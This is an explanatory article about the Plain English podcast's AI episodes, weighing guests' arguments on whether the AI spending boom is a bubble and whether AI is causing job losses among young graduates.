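# Derek Thompson's Plain English podcast on AI, jobs and the AI boom

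## What is Plain English, and how does it cover AI?

*Plain English with Derek Thompson* is an American interview podcast from The Ringer about technology, economics, politics, science and culture. Thompson is a journalist who spent almost 17 years at The Atlantic magazine. He moved his writing to a Substack newsletter in June 2025, according to the podcast's show notes. He and the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote *Abundance*, a 2025 book about why the United States finds it so hard to build things.

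Thompson (2021), in *Introducing Plain English with Derek Thompson*, promised a first episode on November 16, 2021 and new ones every Tuesday and Friday. The show kept that pace in 2022, with 107 episodes, but has averaged about three every two weeks overall. The Ringer, a sports and culture site, publishes it, and Spotify owns it, according to the notes to an episode about Joe Rogan, whose podcast Spotify also carried (The Ringer's *Plain English with Derek Thompson*, 2021). Thompson usually opens with his own remarks and then talks to one guest. By May 2026 the show had 375 episodes with a median length of 52 minutes, and recent ones run closer to an hour.

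According to its episode list, The Ringer's *Plain English with Derek Thompson* released 40 new episodes between October 17, 2025 and May 15, 2026, and ten of them were mainly about AI. The rest dealt with subjects such as the Iran war, cancer drugs, sports betting and the tax system.

### The AI episodes

Thompson began covering AI before ChatGPT was released. In the notes to *The Future of AI Is Thrilling, Terrifying, Confusing, and Fascinating* (2022), a May interview, he suggested that historians might one day rank AI as the decade's most important long-term development. The title of his hundredth episode, *Why the Future of AI Should Terrify and Thrill You* (2022), again combined fear and excitement. After the reporter Kevin Roose had a very strange conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Thompson compared the new systems to "the discovery of an alien intelligence", except that people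 had trained this one on their own culture. When OpenAI released GPT-4, he devoted *The AI Revolution Could Be Bigger and Weirder Than We Can Imagine* (2023) to what it could do, how it might change work and why some people feared an apocalypse.

By 2025, Thompson's questions about AI had become more economic. *Will AI Usher In the End of Deep Thinking?* (Thompson, 2025) began with a government report showing that AI spending had added more to US growth in the latest quarter than consumer spending had. From then on, he repeatedly returned to whether the spending could pay for itself and how AI would affect jobs. The table lists some of the episodes.

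| Date | Guest | Question |
|---|---|---|
| May 10, 2022 | Steven Johnson, author | What will machines that imitate thought mean for work and morality? |
| Oct 11, 2022 | Kevin Roose, New York Times | What do the year's AI breakthroughs imply? |
| Jan 27, 2023 | Ben Thompson, technology analyst | How will the big technology companies handle ChatGPT? |
| Mar 21, 2023 | Charlie Warzel, The Atlantic | What can GPT-4 do? |
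| Mar 4, 2025 | Mark Henry Phillips, composer | What happens to music when the co-writer is a machine? |
| May 6, 2025 | David Deming, Harvard economist | Why is the job market for new graduates so weak? |
| Aug 6, 2025 | Cal Newport, computer scientist | What do students lose when AI writes their essays? |
| Aug 20, 2025 | Richard White, historian | What can the railroad boom teach about building a new technology? |
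| Sep 23, 2025 | Paul Kedrosky, investor and writer | How could an AI bubble burst? |
| Oct 3, 2025 | Lloyd Minor, Stanford medical dean | Which of AI's medical promises are realistic? |
| Oct 17, 2025 | Azeem Azhar, investor and writer | What if AI is not a bubble? |
| Oct 24, 2025 | Ethan Mollick, Wharton professor | What happens when AI learns to do our jobs? |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Anton Korinek, economist | What would AGI do to wages, prices and politics? |
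| Feb 13, 2026 | Josh Tyrangiel, The Atlantic | Is America ready for AI's effect on jobs? |
| Mar 9, 2026 | Dean Ball, former White House adviser | What does the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic mean? |
| Mar 17, 2026 | Paul Kedrosky | Is AI still a bubble now that revenue is climbing? |
| Mar 27, 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | Why build a technology you call dangerous? |
| Apr 10, 2026 | Rogé Karma, The Atlantic | Is AI to blame for young graduates' troubles? |
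| Apr 21, 2026 | Kevin Roose | How dangerous is Anthropic's Mythos model? |
| May 12, 2026 | Alex Imas, economist | What if the AI job apocalypse is not happening? |
| Jun 5, 2026 | Adam Green, neuroscientist | What does AI do to creativity? |
| Oct 6, 2026 | Kevin Roose | What do the rivals in the AI race want? |
| Oct 20, 2026 | Ethan Mollick | If AI is so capable, where is the revolution? |
| Oct 23, 2026 | Ara Kharazian, economist | Who is actually paying for AI? |

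The podcast's coverage of AI is not only about money. In *What 400,000 Essays Reveal About AI and Creativity*, Thompson summarized Green's research as suggesting that AI makes people's writing more polished and may make their ideas more alike. AI also comes up in episodes on other subjects. In October 2026, The Ringer released an interview with the physician Ashish Jha that was mostly about a rumored plague outbreak in Russia but also covered how AI could make biological weapons easier to obtain.

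The Ringer publishes a paragraph or two of notes with each episode. They give the question and sometimes the guest's conclusion, but seldom the reasoning, so they are mainly evidence of what Thompson wanted to ask. For some interviews, Thompson publishes an edited transcript in his newsletter, which is good evidence of what the guest argued. *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs* (2026), for example, contains the Tyrangiel conversation and includes a warning that the edit makes both speakers sound slightly more articulate than they were.

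### Terms

The argument about a bubble concerns capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centers. Much of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much of the computing power goes to frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. In an infrastructure bubble, companies build more of a useful technology than its revenue can pay for, and losses follow. The technology itself can still work well, which is why Thompson brought in a historian of the railroads.

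Annual recurring revenue is a company's current subscription and usage income, expressed as a yearly rate. A company that takes in $1 billion this month has annual recurring revenue of $12 billion. If it is growing fast, that figure is much higher than what it earned over the past year.

In the episodes on work, an AI-exposed job is one in which current AI can do a large share of the tasks. A worker in an exposed job won't necessarily lose it, because the employer may want more of the work done. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with little supervision. The examples in the Tyrangiel interview are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run computer programs.

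Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. This definition is close to the wording in *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics* (Thompson, 2025). It leaves out physical work, so a world with AGI could still have a shortage of plumbers. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving the next AI with little or no human help, so that progress compounds. Guests do not always use the term this way. Tyrangiel described "recursive AI" as AI that can teach itself, then immediately turned to AI that can install other AI inside a company. Installing AI this way speeds up adoption but doesn't necessarily make any model more capable.

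### One side, then the other

Thompson stated his method most plainly when he introduced Jack Clark. In *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It's Building It Anyway*, Thompson (2026) wrote that coverage of AI tends to be one-sided, and that he wanted a listener who had heard an intelligent case for one side to hear a "countervailing take" in the next episode. Clark provided that take in response to Kedrosky, who had called AI a bubble ten days before. Thompson also countered the bubble claim himself, noting that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had gone from $9 billion in December 2025 to about $20 billion in March 2026.

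Thompson was presenting opposing views in separate episodes before he took an interest in the AI boom. In July 2022, according to The Ringer's *Plain English with Derek Thompson*, the show ran the case against cryptocurrency and then the case for it on consecutive days. The opposing episodes on AI have been further apart. Azhar answered Kedrosky's first interview more than three weeks after it aired. Tyrangiel's warning about jobs came out in February 2026, and Imas made the case against an AI job apocalypse in May. Regular listeners hear both sides, but someone who clicks on a single headline hears only one, and the headlines are unqualified. Kedrosky's second interview, for example, was titled *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026).

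Thompson often invites guests who argue against his own leaning at the time. In October 2025 he thought AI was a bubble but disliked that practically everyone else had started to think so too, so he invited Azhar to argue the opposite. By March 2026 the rise of AI agents had begun to change his mind, so he asked Kedrosky back to test the new view. This is a sound habit for a journalist, but it doesn't give both sides equal time. The show replayed Kedrosky's first interview in January 2026 as one of its best of the year and did not replay Azhar's, so by the end of March the bubble case had aired three times.

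Equal time would not fix the harder problem, which is that one guest can have much stronger evidence than the other. The guests also never meet, so Azhar did not have to address Kedrosky's figures unless Thompson raised them. A good deal therefore depends on the interviewer, and Thompson did this part of the job well with Clark. He pointed out that American law does not let private companies build nuclear weapons and that Anthropic had compared AI to nuclear weapons, then asked why private companies should build AI for profit. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars and scooters as well as weapons. Thompson responded that the industry uses the nuclear comparison to argue for export controls and government attention, and asked why it stops applying when the subject is private ownership.

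Several guests also have money at stake. Kedrosky and Azhar are investors, and Clark co-founded a company whose value depends on the answers he gives. The show notes state these occupations but list no holdings. The show has disclosed more on other subjects. The Ringer's notes for a September 2025 episode on weight-loss drugs name the drug companies that had supported one guest's research. A month later, in the notes to an episode on gambling, Thompson mentioned The Ringer's close relationship with the betting company FanDuel. The AI episodes could use similar disclosures, because listeners can't tell from a guest's argument what his financial interest is. An investor who has bet on falling prices, for example, gains from talk of a bubble.

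Thompson does not fully agree with any camp in the AI debate. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Thompson (2026) divided the debate into teams: doomers, who expect catastrophe; accelerationists, who want to build faster; skeptics; and forecasters who disagree about whether AI is a bubble. He thinks the doomers are right about AI's risk, the accelerationists are right about its promise, and the skeptics are right that both can overstate their cases. He did not say what either bubble camp gets right, and offered only the Anthropic revenue figure, which counts against one of them.

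These verdicts are easy to hold at the same time because they are so general. Hardly any accelerationist denies that AI carries some risk. The teams disagree about how large the risk is, how soon it arrives and what anyone should give up to reduce it, and they cannot all be right on those points.

### Listeners who think AI is worthless

Thompson says he has been criticized from two sides. In February 2026 he wrote that he worried about getting a reputation among East Coast journalists as a "mindless AI booster", because he had reported that the technology already mattered economically. A few months earlier, at an event in San Francisco, AI builders and investors had yelled at him, somewhat playfully, over an article suggesting that AI might be a bubble. Both complaints concern his reporting in general more than the podcast. Either side could have a point, so criticism from both doesn't show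 that he has the balance right.

He replied that people who seem to be having one argument are having four. They disagree about whether AI is useful, whether it can think, whether it is a bubble and whether it is good or bad for us. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. AI can help a scientist draft a paper without meeting any philosopher's definition of thought. It can also do valuable work and still lose its investors a lot of money if the revenue comes too late, which was roughly Thompson's own view for much of 2025. Separating the four questions is more useful than the list of teams because we can check each one against the evidence.

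Thompson opened the Tyrangiel interview with a cruder division for a general audience, sorting listeners into two groups. One believes AI will have a massive impact on jobs and the economy, and perhaps on people's sense of who they are. The other believes it is vaporware that billionaires talk up and that doesn't help anybody do anything. He expected the conversation to mostly serve the believers, so he asked Tyrangiel to first tell the doubters why they are skeptical and why they are wrong.

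Tyrangiel began by sympathizing with people who decided to stay out of AI, which he called a fairly logical response. ChatGPT arrived near the end of a pandemic, when they were already worried about politics and the climate. After 15 years of social media, they were also put off by the "hairball of motives" behind its makers and the fortunes involved. But he said he is skeptical for a living and finds the technology remarkable. He also thinks it is entering a fractured system, which makes misuse very likely.

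Thompson then suggested that the split exists because every exchange with a chatbot is different. A programmer can find that it has changed the job forever, while somebody else, trying in good faith, gets nothing from it. By contrast, if a train carried a bushel of wheat from Chicago to New York in 1870, everybody could agree on what the train had done. Tyrangiel said that journalists often found early on that they could not trust the output, and that the prose is still a little corny. Friends of his in finance say that slide decks that used to take six hours now take six minutes. In medicine, software listens to the appointment and fills in the records, provided the doctor speaks the whole examination aloud. Younger doctors have adapted and save an hour or two a day, he said, while older ones do not want to change how they work.

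This only half answers the doubters. Distrust of the people who build AI is a reason to avoid it, but it has no bearing on whether the software works. On that point, Tyrangiel offered his own judgment and reports from people he knows, but no measurements. The question was also loaded, because it assumed the skeptics are wrong. Thompson treats them better in his written introduction, where he describes friends in television news and marketing who have tried the tools repeatedly and found them underwhelming, and allows that they may be right about their own work.

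## Is the AI boom a bubble?

The guests who argue about a bubble on *Plain English* mostly agree that AI is useful but disagree about whether it will earn enough to pay for the chips and data centers that companies are building. Thompson put that question to three people in four episodes. The investor Paul Kedrosky said in two of them that the boom is a bubble. Another investor, Azeem Azhar, argued that it was not one yet, and the economist Ara Kharazian brought data on what businesses pay for AI.

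### Kedrosky's first interview

In *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst*, released on September 23, 2025, Thompson began by saying that American technology companies would spend $300 billion to $400 billion on AI that year and were nowhere near earning that much from it. Kedrosky, a partner at the venture capital firm SK Ventures who writes a newsletter that many hedge funds read, had noticed that the money was going to a few companies and a few places, such as Northern Virginia, yet looked large enough to affect national statistics. He calculated that data center spending accounted for about half of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. A sudden stop in construction could therefore push a slow year into recession.

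The estimate is rough. Kedrosky told the economist Paul Krugman in December that he had added up what the companies said they were spending, because official statistics do not separate AI from other equipment and buildings (Krugman, 2025, *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*). He also thinks the companies announce giant budgets partly to scare off rivals, which is a reason to discount the announcements. And GDP leaves out imports, so a chip made in Taiwan adds less to American output than its price.

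Chips make up 50 to 60 percent of a data center's cost, Kedrosky said. Most of the rest goes on cooling and energy, and a relatively small part on the building. Unlike the rails and fiber-optic cable built in earlier booms, which last for decades, the chips have a short life. He told Krugman that a data center full of AI chips is like "a warehouse full of bananas". He attributed this more to wear than to the release of better chips, which is the usual explanation. Companies that train a model run the chips at full capacity day and night, under constant heat. Answering users' questions wears the chips less, because demand falls at night.

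The yearly cost of the chips depends heavily on how long they last. If companies spend $400 billion and 60 percent of it, $240 billion, buys chips, then by the author's arithmetic the chips cost $40 billion a year over six years or $80 billion a year over three. The companies pay the cash up front either way. But if they plan on six years and the chips last three, they will have understated their costs by $40 billion a year and must then write off the remaining $120 billion.

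Thompson and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee later looked for signs of this in *Six reasons to think there's an AI bubble* (Lee and Thompson, 2025). They noted that the hyperscalers spread the cost of chips over five or six years, while skeptics expect them to need new top-end chips every two. As a counterexample, they cited the A100, a chip that helped train GPT-4. Cloud customers were still paying to use the oldest units, which were about five years old. This is good evidence against a two-year life, but it comes from a period when computing power was scarce, and Lee and Thompson accepted that companies might retire old chips early if demand cooled. A chip is worth running only while somebody will pay more than the cost of its electricity, so its useful life depends on demand as well as on heat.

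Kedrosky also objected to the financing. Some technology companies pay for data centers through special purpose vehicles, which are separate legal entities set up with private investment firms. The entity builds the data center and buys the chips, so the spending does not appear on the technology company's books. Meta reportedly sought about $29 billion this way in the summer of 2025. Lee and Thompson were not sure that anything shady was going on, since the same companies were boasting to investors about how much they spent. They were more concerned about who would bear the losses, because the investment firms invest money for pension funds and insurers, so a crash would hurt retirees and policyholders too.

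Kedrosky said the AI boom would do some harm even without a crash. In the 1990s, he said, telecom companies absorbed so much capital that small American manufacturers could not raise money cheaply, just as Chinese competition was growing. He saw the same thing happening with data centers. A private equity firm with $500 billion to invest would rather write a few enormous checks than keep track of dozens of small factories.

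Thompson later said that the interview had "utterly convinced" him. On October 2 he published a transcript with his own introduction, *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (2025). In it, he predicted that AI would "rise first, crash second, and eventually change the world". He compared more than $500 billion of projected yearly spending with the $12 billion that American consumers paid for AI services. This exaggerated the gap because it left out what businesses paid.

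### Azhar's reply

Two weeks later, Thompson was uneasy about how many people thought AI was a bubble. Jeff Bezos, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs and even the chairman of OpenAI's board had all said something similar in public. In *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, Thompson (2025) wondered whether such complete agreement was a sign that everyone was wrong. He also noticed that hardly anyone was acting on the belief. Investors kept buying, and Amazon still planned to spend over $100 billion that year.

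Azhar, the guest Thompson chose to argue against the idea of a bubble, had supplied one of the most alarming figures in its favor. He estimated that AI companies would take in about $60 billion in 2025, while data center spending would be roughly $400 billion, or six to seven times as much. The ratio was about four for telecom companies in the dot-com years and two for railroads in the 1870s. Chip life matters so much because $60 billion in revenue would cover the chips in the example above at $40 billion a year but not at $80 billion, before counting power or staff.

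In *Everybody Thinks AI Is a Bubble. What If They're Wrong?* (Thompson, 2025), released on October 17, Azhar nevertheless argued that the boom was not yet a bubble. He defines a bubble as a sustained market fall of 40 to 50 percent together with a steep, lasting drop in construction spending, and neither had happened. Revenue was growing quickly, and the main builders were very profitable companies that could pay for most of the work themselves.

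He was largely right on that last point at the time. Lee and Thompson found in November that Google, Microsoft and Meta had not needed to borrow much. Oracle was the exception, with more than $100 billion in debt and a profit margin of only 14 percent on renting out Nvidia's chips.

Azhar's definition can identify a bubble only after it has burst, when an investor has already lost 40 or 50 percent. It makes the claim that AI is a bubble checkable, but it doesn't answer Kedrosky's question of whether a fall was coming.

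Thompson granted that there was "a strong case" against a repeat of the dot-com years, but Azhar did not persuade him. In March 2026, Thompson wrote that he had been very certain AI was a bubble and had changed his mind only in the previous few weeks.

### Kedrosky returns

Customers had adopted the new AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI so fast that revenue seemed to be catching up with spending after all. Thompson suspected he was becoming too optimistic. Kedrosky's second interview came out on March 17, 2026.

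Kedrosky said Americans had overbuilt canals, railroads, rural electricity and fiber-optic cable, and each time the new assets could not earn enough to repay the debt behind them. He ranked AI among the five or so largest booms of this kind and said that if it did not end in a crash, it would be the first in modern economic history. That claim is too strong, because the interstate highways were also a huge construction project and caused no such crash. The federal government paid for them and did not need them to turn a profit. The pattern holds better for privately financed projects. AI is overwhelmingly privately financed, so the highway example does little to weaken his argument about AI.

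He then argued that the present boom is unusually fragile. Loose credit, real estate, new technology and government policy have each fed earlier bubbles, and he said no previous infrastructure boom had combined all four. He didn't estimate how much each one adds to the risk. The combination may be a reason for investors to be careful, but it can't be used to predict how large the losses will be or when they will come.

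The best part of Kedrosky's case is his explanation of how sensible people produce a bubble. A property developer who leases a data center to a hyperscaler has one of the safest tenants in the world. The lender sees a good borrower, and the technology company expects only two or three firms to survive and wants to be one of them. Each decision is defensible, but together they lead to too much building. Economists call this a rational bubble. Kedrosky's argument doesn't depend on anyone being stupid or dishonest, so evidence that the hyperscalers are well run would not refute it.

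Kedrosky drew most of his figures from the railroads. He told Thompson that investors abandoned roughly half of the track laid in the peak building years, and that the overbuilding led to a series of financial crashes that bankrupted many companies and banks. He dated the crashes to 1873, 1878 and 1887, although historians usually treat 1873 and 1893 as the great railroad panics. Despite the crashes, railroads made up about 62 percent of the value of the American stock market by 1900, compared with around 60 percent for technology companies today.

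That last parallel is weaker than it sounds, because today's figure covers the whole technology sector, including many businesses that made money long before ChatGPT. The railroads also reached their share after the crashes, so their figure shows that the survivors did well and gives little reason to avoid investing. The abandoned track is better evidence for Kedrosky's point that railroads were a very good idea and people still built far too many of them. Thompson had heard much the same from the historian Richard White, who told him that corrupt and incompetent men built the transcontinental lines, caused repeated depressions and transformed the country.

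### Does fast revenue growth refute the argument?

Anthropic's annual recurring revenue jumped from $9 billion to about $20 billion between December 2025 and March 2026, a sign of demand for AI. OpenAI was also reportedly adding $1 billion of annualized revenue every week. The payments company Stripe said that AI firms were growing faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen.

This is strong evidence against the version of the argument Thompson had believed. He had taken it from the economist Carlota Perez, who found that investors in a new technology tend to build first and wait too long for customers, so a crash comes before the golden age. By March the customers were arriving, and Thompson called the AI boom a rare exception, with both a historic rate of spending and a historic surge in revenue.

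Kedrosky claims that the industry's income will fall short of what it has built and borrowed, and Anthropic's revenue growth does not refute him. The forecast for private AI spending in 2026 had risen above $700 billion, and whether revenue could close the gap depended almost entirely on how long the growth lasted. If Anthropic's recurring revenue had kept more than doubling every three months, it would have passed $200 billion by the end of 2026, but one quarter's growth rate cannot show that this pace would continue. Recurring revenue also leaves out costs, so it cannot show whether the sales were profitable.

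Kedrosky and Thompson discussed why the boom might slow. The early buyers of agents were mostly software engineers, so the boom might be a "sugar high" that would fade once most engineers had the tools. By October, Kharazian had the data to test that prediction.

### Who pays for AI?

Kharazian is the chief economist of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 American businesses, so he sees what companies pay, while most surveys record what companies say they use. His episode came out on October 23, 2026, and he presented the evidence in his newsletter.

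*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. The typical firm in that top 1 percent spent $10,200 per employee per month in October, while the median firm spent $16.32. Most of the heavy spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies that depend on venture capital. If investors stop funding startups, many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's biggest customers will cut back at the same time.

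Kharazian's data support an older worry about circular financing. In the dot-com years, equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to network operators, who used it to buy the lenders' equipment. The lenders counted these sales as revenue until the operators defaulted. Kedrosky (2026) noted in *Nine Charts on the AI Boom* that venture investors back 80 percent of the largest AI spenders, against 13 percent of median ones. 许 gave an example in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The investment firm Coatue put money into the company behind Cursor, a coding tool that buys computing from Anthropic. Coatue also owns a stake in Anthropic, which becomes more valuable as Anthropic's revenue rises. Anthropic's revenue from Cursor is real as long as programmers want the tool, but some of it comes from investors' money and not yet from profits.

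The surge slowed over the summer. Spending hardly grew in August or September and rose 1.65 percent in October. According to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), the heaviest spenders peaked in July, and Anthropic's growth in dollars stalled in the same quarter.

Businesses were using more AI but paying less for each piece of work. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell 21 percent in a month. If that price drop applies to all the spending he tracks, usage must have risen by nearly 29 percent to produce October's small increase in spending. In an earlier letter, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026), he attributed falling prices to competition from cheaper models. Optimists expect lower prices to increase usage so much that total spending still rises.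 So far, lower prices and higher usage have roughly cancelled out, which is good for customers but bad for anyone who borrowed to build a data center.

The "sugar high" prediction has held up fairly well. Engineering teams still accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October, but their spending had fallen from its summer high. Customer support's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian doubts support can replace engineering as a source of growth, because a chatbot that handles complaints can often run on a cheap model.

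He has also looked for agents that work without people. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026), he and Ryan Stevens found that businesses' AI use drops at weekends, much as their ordinary card spending does. Sunday's share of the week's AI use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The test is clever, but it measures when people start the work more than how much the agent does alone. An engineer who sets an agent a six-hour task on Tuesday morning looks the same in these figures as one who types questions all day. The weekend drop does suggest that AI use still rises and falls with the number of people at their desks, which limits how fast revenue can grow.

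Two cautions apply to all of Ramp's figures. First, short stalls have misled people before. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported one in June 2025, and the newsletter Growth Unhinged reported a fall that September, only months before the surge that changed Thompson's mind. However, those figures counted how many firms paid for AI, while the 2026 stall is in dollars spent, which matter more for repaying debt. Second, Ramp's customers may be unusual. Nearly 57 percent of them pay for AI, whereas *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most American firms use it lightly or not at all. That could leave room for growth, but firms outside technology have so far not followed the heavy users, and Kharazian sees little sign that they are starting to.

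### Borrowing and share prices in late 2026

Azhar's best argument in 2025 was that rich companies were paying for the boom out of their own profits, but that argument has weakened. In March 2026 Thompson published a JP Morgan analysis in which AI construction took a growing share of the hyperscalers' revenue and cash, most of all at Meta. By late October Kedrosky was writing about what he called the largest wave of debt issuance in history. He has argued that AI is a bubble for more than a year, so his claim deserves some caution. But companies have less time to wait for customers when they build with debt instead of profits.

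Lenders have started to tell strong borrowers from weak ones. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays about 7 percent on most of its debt because its signed customers have excellent credit. But buyers want 15 to 16 percent on the bonds that would fund its next data centers, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). That adds at least $80 million in interest each year for every $1 billion borrowed. Credit is no longer loose for everyone, so one of Kedrosky's four ingredients is already running short. If he is right, tighter credit will stop the construction of data centers.

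According to 许, Goldman Sachs calculated that returns on invested capital at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had also fallen, from 40 percent to 25 percent. That is the lowest figure since Goldman's data begin in 2016, though most businesses would still be very happy with it.

U.S. share prices do not yet meet Azhar's test. Kedrosky noted that the seven largest technology stocks were up 8 percent for the year in late October. Chinese share prices are closer to meeting it, since the STAR 50 index, which is weighted toward AI companies, rose 64 percent through June and then fell 40 percent by late October. A fall that large is within Azhar's range if it lasts, although it only returned the index to about where it was before the rise.

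Kedrosky's case has therefore grown stronger since March, though it remains unproven. Companies are borrowing more, a few customers supply most of the revenue, and falling prices have offset most of the growth in use. But the large losses that would complete an infrastructure bubble have not occurred, and the biggest builders can still afford to wait for customers.

Thompson has also moved partway back toward his earlier position. On October 8 he published a list of facts about AI and the economy, which Neely (2026) summarized in *Over 90% of AI spend comes from the top 10% of customers*. The list included the facts that Americans took up AI extraordinarily fast and that fewer than 3 percent of US households pay for a subscription. By the Kharazian episode two weeks later, he was no longer making either his confident prediction of 2025 or his hopeful one of March. In his notes to *The AI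 Story Wall Street Doesn't Want to Hear*, Thompson (2026) wrote that the industry can carry its debt, and the builders will look farsighted, as long as businesses raise their AI spending each year. If they don't, today's chips could turn out to have been built for demand that never appeared.

That position is reasonable, but its condition is too easy to meet. October's growth of 1.65 percent, repeated every month, would come to about 22 percent a year. Businesses would be paying more for AI every year, but an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars annually on chips that wear out could still go broke before those payments covered its costs.

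## Will AI take people's jobs?

AI companies need businesses to pay them far more than they do now, and one way to earn that money is to automate work that employees do today. A boom that pays off for investors could therefore be bad for workers. Thompson discussed this worry in the spring of 2025, when recent college graduates were having unusual trouble finding jobs.

### Graduates who can't find work

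In *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market*, which The Atlantic published on April 30, 2025, Thompson compared the unemployment rate of young college graduates with the overall rate. For four decades, the graduates' rate had almost always been lower. Now it was 5.8 percent, the worst on record relative to the overall rate. Thompson thought the job market for young people might never have recovered from the pandemic, or that a degree might be worth less than it used to be. He also suggested that firms might be using AI for the reading and report writing they once gave to new hires. But he doubted that AI explained all of the change, because productivity was not surging and a New York Fed survey of firms had found that AI had a negligible effect on hiring.

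A week later he asked the Harvard economist David Deming about the puzzle in *The Job Market for Young Grads Is Flashing Red* (2025). Deming thought the business cycle was the most likely cause. Hiring a graduate is an investment that takes a few years to pay off, and companies delay investments when the economy looks uncertain.

Over the summer, several analysts convinced Thompson that AI was not to blame for young people's job losses. Then a Stanford study of payroll records found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger* (2025), Thompson called the study the "single most compelling evidence" that AI was already affecting young workers.

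The episode *Are Young People Screwed?*, released on November 12, 2025, was more skeptical. Its guests were Ben Carlson and Michael Batnick of the podcast Animal Spirits. Carlson made the case that young people are screwed, mostly because of housing costs. Batnick replied that unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 was 3.4 percentage points above the overall rate, less than the average gap of 3.8 points since 1990. This is consistent with Thompson's earlier figures, which showed young graduates losing their usual advantage, because Thompson counted only people with degrees and Batnick counted everyone of that age. In an essay with the same title, Thompson concluded that the gloomy story was "only true enough to be dangerous".

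His guest on April 10, 2026 was Rogé Karma, who covers economics for The Atlantic. In *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal*, Karma described a "Big Freeze" in which employers were firing few people but also hiring at the lowest rate since 2010. Overall unemployment was near 4 percent, compared with close to 10 percent in 2010. Thompson compared the economy to a full hotel, which is comfortable for the guests but no use to anyone outside. In the article the episode was based on, *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?* (2026), Karma judged that blaming AI for the weak market was wrong, or at least premature.

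The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, agrees with him. Its *Class of 2026* reports weak hiring across industries and notes that the information sector, which people often assume is the most exposed to AI, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. Sector is a crude measure of exposure to AI, though, because hospitals and retailers also employ programmers and accountants.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

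A general freeze explains why newcomers do worse than people who already have jobs, but not why some newcomers do much worse than others. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found this difference among newcomers when they updated the Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August. They use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then follow employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

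Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall for young workers was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. Thompson reported 13 percent that summer, but that figure came from a different calculation, so comparing it with 19 percent would exaggerate the change.

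Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI to help with their own work.

This is decent evidence that AI is part of the cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and may still be widening. High rates also give employers no obvious reason to avoid only the young people in jobs that AI can automate. But the gap shrinks when the economists account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of it opened before ChatGPT. The economists add in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), that their estimates within firms have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

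The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause, because hiring began to fall in 2022, when AI could do little office work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported in February that, with the broadest controls, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the recent losses than of the whole gap.

The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. According to Prof G Media's *War on the Young*, researchers at the London School of Economics, Oxford and the New York Fed found that the AI effect nearly disappears once they control for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap remains after a similar control. Nobody has reconciled these results, so it is unclear how much of the 19 percent is due to AI.

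### Who will train the experts?

Employers that stop hiring beginners may eventually run short of experienced people. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, discussed this problem in his second interview with Thompson, on October 20, 2026. In Thompson's summary, AI makes experts more powerful while automating the junior work through which people become experts. Their first conversation, *What Happens When AI Learns to Do Our Jobs* (2025), had a broader subject. In its notes, Thompson described Mollick as someone who wants to understand what happens when huge numbers of people use AI to make themselves more productive "or even, at times, obsolete".

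The payroll records fit Mollick's claim fairly well. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Language models learn from text, so they are more likely to match what a graduate learned in class than what an experienced worker learned on the job.

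But AI sometimes helps novices more than experts. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a research review by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a study of a large call center. An AI assistant raised productivity there by 15 percent overall and by 30 percent among novices and less-skilled workers, while the most skilled did not improve. In Kenya, by contrast, access to an AI assistant lowered the profits of less-skilled entrepreneurs, who tended to follow generic advice that did not suit their businesses. AI seems to help beginners most when a standard answer is good enough, while experience matters more when someone has to judge the answer.

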